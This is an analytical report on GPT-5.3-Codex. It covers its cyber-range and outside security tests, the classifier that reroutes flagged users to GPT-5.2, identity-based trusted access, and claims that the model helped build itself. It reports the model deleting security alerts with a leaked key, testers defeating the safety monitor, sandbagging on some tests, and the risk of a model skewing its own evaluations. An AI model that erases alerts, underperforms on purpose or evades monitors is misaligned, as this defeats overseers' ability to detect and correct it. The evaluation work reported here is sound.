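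GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex failed, and failed one that GPT-5.2-Codex passed, Leaked Token. If two equally good models differed on six scenarios, they would split five to one or more unevenly about 22% of the time. Without Leaked Token, the split is five to none, which would happen about 6% of the time.

OpenAI's account of individual runs makes it more likely that the improvement is real. In one new scenario, the agent has to work out how a modified server program behaves and exploit it. GPT-5.3-Codex did this without help, while earlier models succeeded only when OpenAI gave them technical details that they would normally have to find themselves. It was also the first model to complete a scenario in which the agent's connection to the target keeps failing.

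### What one success in 16 hides

OpenAI runs each Cyber Range scenario 16 times and counts it as passed if the agent succeeds at least once. This suits a test meant to give early warning, since an attacker may need only one success and can often afford to retry. In Irregular's December tests of GPT-5.2-Codex, the average API cost per success ranged from $5.90 to $32.80, depending on the type of challenge.

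But the rule treats a model that succeeds once the same as one that succeeds 16 times. A model with a 5% chance per attempt passes 56% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^16 ≈ 0.56

Two equally capable models with that 5% chance would get different results on the scenario about half the time. Luck could help explain why GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed more scenarios than the newer GPT-5.2-Codex. On a real network, the 15 failures might also alert the defenders before the one success. OpenAI didn't publish the number of successes per scenario, so the 80% doesn't show how reliably GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded.

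The simulated networks are also easier than real ones because they have no defenders who could interrupt the agent and lack most of the irrelevant files and old accounts that build up on a network people use. Two of the three scenarios GPT-5.3-Codex failed were new ones, on evading detection and on attacking network infrastructure.

GPT-5.3-Codex also found a fault in OpenAI's test setup, a logging service that exposed secrets. In the scenario on evading detection, it used a key from a log to delete the alerts it had set off. After OpenAI fixed this, the model kept trying similar shortcuts without success. In another scenario, it recovered a password from the logging service. Once OpenAI had fixed the fault, it solved that scenario as intended. OpenAI counts exploiting such mistakes as a realistic skill because a real intruder would do it too.

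### Outside tests

Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex found it "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. Irregular gave the models three kinds of self-contained challenge and counted a run as successful if the agent retrieved a hidden flag. The table includes Irregular's earlier results for GPT-5.2-Codex as well as those from this comparison.

| Challenges | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex, earlier |
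|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 86% | 68% | 100% | 79% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 72% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% | 49% |

The general model, GPT-5.2, did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in every category. GPT-5.3-Codex showed no gain in vulnerability research, even though OpenAI had trained it directly to find software vulnerabilities.

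The comparison is imperfect because the harnesses differed. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex with web search, and restarted it when it gave up or asked for hints. It ran the other two models in its own harness, Irregular Agent. In its earlier evaluation, Irregular called GPT-5.2-Codex through OpenAI's API and used only medium and hard challenges. GPT-5.2-Codex's network score fell by 11 points between the two evaluations, so much of GPT-5.3-Codex's 18-point lead in that category may be due to the setup.

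Irregular also ran a harder benchmark, in which the agent has to combine many techniques into one operation. *CyScenarioBench* explains that tests of isolated tasks miss the uncertainty of real operations and the way each step depends on earlier ones. GPT-5.3-Codex didn't complete any of the scenarios. It often identified a plausible way in, but lost track of the operation over several stages or failed to adapt when an early assumption was wrong. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex reports that it hadn't completed any either.

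This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of "coherent progress through multi-step operations" on Cyber Range. The most likely explanation is that Irregular's scenarios are harder, but neither organisation ran the other's tests.

Better evidence of practical skill comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which used GPT-5.3-Codex to look for new bugs in open- and closed-source software. OpenAI reports that the model was still producing new findings after 50 million tokens, tens of hours of analysis and many compactions. OpenAI doesn't give the number of bugs or their severity, but the results are directly relevant to the second part of its definition of High, the automated discovery of flaws that matter. The evidence for the first part, automating whole attacks on defended targets, is much weaker.

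### Switching users to GPT-5.2

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful requests, such as writing malware, while still helping with most security work. OpenAI also added an automatic monitor. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model decides whether they involve harmful or high-risk activity. If so, the user's requests may go to GPT-5.2 instead.

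OpenAI tuned the monitor to catch as much as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. On a test set of deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 88.8% of the assistant responses it was supposed to flag, but only 24.1% of its flags were correct. The share of false alarms could be very different in ordinary use, because most conversations are much easier to classify.

Complaints began within a week of the launch. In the Hacker News discussion *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a user with a Pro subscription wrote that Codex had become slower and behaved differently. GPT-5.2 appeared in the user's log for February 12 as the model that had answered. The user later wrote that this had happened again, even after identity verification.

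In a reply quoted on its forum, OpenAI apparently told affected users that they could regain access by verifying their identity, and that it planned to add notices to all versions of Codex to tell people when they had been switched to another model. Until then, a user could be paying for GPT-5.3-Codex and unknowingly judging it by GPT-5.2's work. The difference could be large, since GPT-5.2 scored 15 points lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in OpenAI's tests.

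By April, Codex displayed a notice, but the false alarms continued. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes two users whose accounts OpenAI's system flagged, one during routine work on a user interface and the other while optimising a machine-learning model. OpenAI staff replied to the first, "Thanks for reporting. This will help us tune our classifier." Login code, network protocols and security tests were common triggers. Repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all of a user's requests, not only the suspicious ones.

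These complaints show that mistakes happened, but not how often. It is also unclear how much protection the switch provided. OpenAI calls GPT-5.2 less capable, and its Cyber Range results support this, but GPT-5.2 matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in Irregular's tests. GPT-5.2 followed OpenAI's cybersecurity policy slightly more closely, so some of the protection may come from its refusals.

Determined testers could also get past the monitor. Testers recruited for one exercise spent 1,375 hours and found six methods that defeated it on every sample request. The UK AI Security Institute developed another method in about 10 hours, which succeeded on 77.8% of requests in a test set with up to 200 attempts per request. A single attempt could be far less likely to work, and OpenAI expected its tracking of suspicious accounts to catch people who kept trying.

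### Trusted Access for Cyber

Security professionals often need the kinds of help that the monitor is designed to restrict. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) notes that a request to find vulnerabilities in some code could come from its owner or from someone planning to attack it. The Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which OpenAI launched on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex, uses the person's identity to help tell the two apart.

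Individuals could verify themselves online, and companies could request access for whole teams. Approved users could get help with work such as authorised penetration tests and malware analysis. OpenAI still monitored them and prohibited stealing data, deploying malware or testing systems without permission. It also offered $10 million in API credits for defensive work.

Some customers objected to the checks, including a user in *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud* who complained about having to provide a government ID and a video selfie despite paying $2,400 a year. The Hacker News user's experience suggests that verification didn't always prevent rerouting.

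If OpenAI detected enough suspicious activity from a developer using the API, it could temporarily revoke access to GPT-5.3-Codex and return an error instead of an answer from GPT-5.2. This could interrupt the developer's product, but the developer would know that something had changed.

OpenAI kept this approach for later models. It says that in March 2026, GPT-5.4 became its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability. The company then added more levels of trusted access, and in April it gave approved security specialists GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members have needed such a passkey to keep their access since September 1. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* now rates a newer specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical, the level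 above High.

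## AI research work, including work on the model itself

OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". In the company's examples, staff used Codex to find bugs, manage computers and analyse data for the model's release, and people set the goals. OpenAI published no measurement of how much time this saved. In OpenAI's tests of research engineering, the model did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex, and the company concluded that it did not match a capable mid-career research engineer.

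### What staff used it for

OpenAI listed the examples in its launch announcement. The division into kinds of work is approximate, because some of the tasks overlap.

| Task | Kind of work | Who set the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and debug the training run | Operations and engineering | Research team |
| Track patterns during training, analyse the quality of interactions, propose fixes | Research | Research team |
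| Build applications for comparing the model's behaviour with earlier models' | Engineering | Research team |
| Adapt the harness to the new model | Engineering | Engineering team |
| Find the cause of low cache hit rates and other faults | Engineering | Engineers, after users met strange behaviour |
| Scale GPU clusters as traffic changed | Operations | Engineering team |
| Analyse alpha-test data | Research | A researcher and a data scientist |

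A training run is the long computation that produces a model. OpenAI doesn't describe any particular bug that Codex found in this run, but an invented example shows how the work might go. A researcher sees the model's scores drop overnight and asks Codex why. Codex compares the logs from before and after the drop and finds that some machines are running an old version of the grading software. The researcher confirms this, then decides to update the machines and restart training from the last good copy of the model.

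The engineering tasks mostly improved the product. Finding out why caching was failing helps OpenAI run long tasks much more cheaply, but it doesn't make the model more capable. Scaling GPU clusters means adding or removing machines as demand changes, which conventional software already does by fixed rules. OpenAI doesn't explain what GPT-5.3-Codex did differently from that software, or whether staff approved each change.

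The data analysis is closer to research. Besides the log analysis of how much work the model did per turn, a data scientist used GPT-5.3-Codex to build new data pipelines because the alpha test had produced unusual results. Codex then summarised thousands of data points in under three minutes. OpenAI gives no other timings in its account and doesn't say how long a person would have taken.

### "Instrumental in creating itself"

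GPT-5.3-Codex can't literally have helped create itself, since a model has to exist before it can help anyone. OpenAI says that early versions helped staff train and launch later ones. It's unclear how much of this work the model did, because OpenAI credits several of the tasks to "Codex", the product, which could also run GPT-5.2-Codex. It names GPT-5.3-Codex itself only for the GPU clusters and the alpha-test work. The announcement's opening does credit early versions with debugging the training, but it doesn't give their share of the work.

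Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called headlines that Codex had "built itself" an overstatement. It pointed out that some other software companies were already using AI to manage deployments, debug code and handle test results. The Decoder's headline, which said the model "helped build itself", is closer to what OpenAI described. OpenAI gave no example of the model choosing its own training method, training data or the abilities it should have.

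OpenAI's claim is still plausible because researchers improve a model by repeatedly changing something, running an experiment and studying the result, so time saved on debugging and analysis adds up. In a post that thezvi reproduces, Altman said it was "amazing to watch" how much faster OpenAI shipped the model by using it.

The time an agent saves depends on what else holds up a release. Suppose a release takes ten weeks, with four spent waiting for computers and six on staff work, and a third of the staff work is debugging. If an agent halves the debugging time, the release comes one week, or 10%, sooner. Catching a fault that would have ruined the training run could save much more time.

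Release dates don't show an acceleration either. GPT-5.3-Codex came out 49 days after GPT-5.2-Codex, which came out 29 days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This doesn't disprove OpenAI's claim, because releases differ in size.

OpenAI also wrote in February that many of its researchers and engineers said their jobs were fundamentally different from two months earlier. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that at the start of the year the median researcher had used coding agents "only in modest amounts". The Codex team may have used them far more, but if most researchers were light users in January, the "powerful acceleration" OpenAI announced in February had probably not spread far through its research organisation.

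### Two tests of research engineering

The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for sorting models by dangerous capability, also covers AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level in this category if it is equivalent to "a performant mid-career research engineer". OpenAI used two tests to rule this out for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Monorepo-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce changes to a large internal code repository. The model starts with the code from before a change and a written description of the task. It edits the files using command-line tools and Python, and must pass every hidden test to complete the task. The benchmark resembles SWE-Bench Pro, but its code is internal, so a model is less likely to have been trained on solutions from the public web.

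GPT-5.3-Codex scored close to GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2 on this test. OpenAI shows the scores only in a chart, from which *Enterprise AI Analysis* gives 56% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The model also showed no clear gain on SWE-Bench Pro, where it improved by 0.4 points. Both tests involve making a described change to existing code. OpenAI measured a much larger improvement on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

OpenAI-Proof Q&A is much harder. It consists of 20 problems that occurred at OpenAI, including unexpected losses of performance, odd measurements during training and subtle bugs. Each delayed a major project by at least a day. The benchmark gets its name because each problem also took an OpenAI team more than a day to solve. The agent gets the code and the records of the original runs, and must explain the cause.

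*Enterprise AI Analysis* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 6% on the 20-problem test. The March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 lists GPT-5.2-Codex at 8.33%, which OpenAI described as the highest score of any model. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex solved about 1.2 problems and GPT-5.2-Codex about 1.7. One attempt at each problem can only produce a multiple of 5%, so OpenAI must have averaged several attempts; 8.33% would fit five correct answers in 60 attempts.

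thezvi wanted OpenAI to find out why the newer model had got worse, and raised the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The suspicion has some basis. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. But a difference of half a problem needs no such explanation, because chance could easily produce it.

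### How firmly the tests rule out High

The two results make it unlikely that GPT-5.3-Codex could replace a research engineer, but they are weak evidence for ruling it out. OpenAI did not publish a pass mark or a mid-career engineer's score for either test. An engineer working alone might also fail many problems that took a team more than a day.

OpenAI's December tests of GPT-5.2-Codex were broader. They included MLE-bench, in which an agent builds and trains models for data-science competitions, and PaperBench, in which it reproduces published AI research from scratch. GPT-5.2-Codex scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model on a ten-paper version of PaperBench. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card has no results for either benchmark. OpenAI later blamed infrastructure problems for the missing MLE-bench score. The published tests of GPT-5.3-Codex therefore cover making a described change and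 diagnosing a past failure, but not designing and running experiments, which is a large part of research.

OpenAI's observations of how its models perform in internal use are consistent with the test scores. The GPT-5.4 system card mentions "limited coherence and goal sustenance" in models like GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had observed while monitoring that use. A model that loses track of the goal partway through a project isn't doing an engineer's job, even if the individual pieces of code are good.

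### Why a model can fail the tests and still help

A researcher can use an agent that is usually wrong, as long as its wrong answers are quick to spot. The average time saved by asking it about a problem is

time saved = p × T − c

where p is the chance that its answer is right, T is the time the researcher would otherwise need and c is the time it takes to check the answer. Take a problem that would cost an eight-hour day, and an agent that explains such problems 6% of the time. If checking takes 10 minutes, asking saves 0.06 × 480 − 10, or about 19 minutes on average. If checking takes an hour, asking loses 31 minutes.

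Everyday work is also easier than OpenAI-Proof Q&A, which excludes bugs that people fixed within a few hours. If the agent finds the cause of an ordinary one-hour bug 60% of the time and checking its answer takes five minutes, it saves about half an hour per bug on average. A team that handles dozens of these bugs a week would notice the difference, even if the agent solved none of the benchmark's 20 hard problems.

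People also make up for much of what the model lacks by picking the problem, noticing when the agent is following a false lead and restarting it with a better question. OpenAI's staff needed only an assistant, but the High threshold concerns a model that can do an engineer's job, so the tests allow no such help.

### A model that examines its own test results

OpenAI used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to diagnose test results and evaluations, so the model helped produce some of the evidence about itself. A mistake in that work could make the model look better or worse than it is, and a deceptive model could skew the results on purpose. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, noted that Anthropic had similarly used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug its own evaluation software under time pressure, and that Anthropic had itself identified the risk.

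Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better than earlier models and human experts at sabotaging machine-learning work when told to, although it rarely behaved deceptively.

OpenAI monitored its staff's use of Codex through the standard harnesses, and took the results as a sign that the model had a low tendency to misbehave. But the monitoring happened after the fact, so it could reveal sabotage but not prevent it. thezvi believed that OpenAI had not properly considered the risks of a model helping to create itself.

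### What OpenAI measured later

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up to the September report with the same main title, estimates how often the company's agents finish researchers' tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures.

| Estimated human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
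| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The March column comes closest to measuring GPT-5.3-Codex's performance in real research work. The model was a month old by then, but OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, and its staff may also have used unreleased models. The 23% rate is far below the roughly two in three that METR's curve predicts for GPT-5.3-Codex on two-hour tasks. Research tasks inside a company are probably messier than METR's.

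Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs models for users. Monitoring, which suits these agents well, was one of the first uses OpenAI listed for Codex in February. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

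These estimates are somewhat uncertain. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcomes of researchers' sessions and excluded the sessions the agent couldn't judge. The report also found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

Use of the agents has grown much faster than their success rate. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the median user in its research department generated 56 times as much output with Codex in June 2026 as in November 2025. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day a person in the research organisation worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* objects that OpenAI hasn't shown a matching gain in scientific output. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing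 power, so OpenAI's data can't separate the effect of the agents from that of the extra computing power.

OpenAI expects research to speed up less than one might infer from these figures, because the tasks that agents can't do will take up more of researchers' time. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output in August, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.
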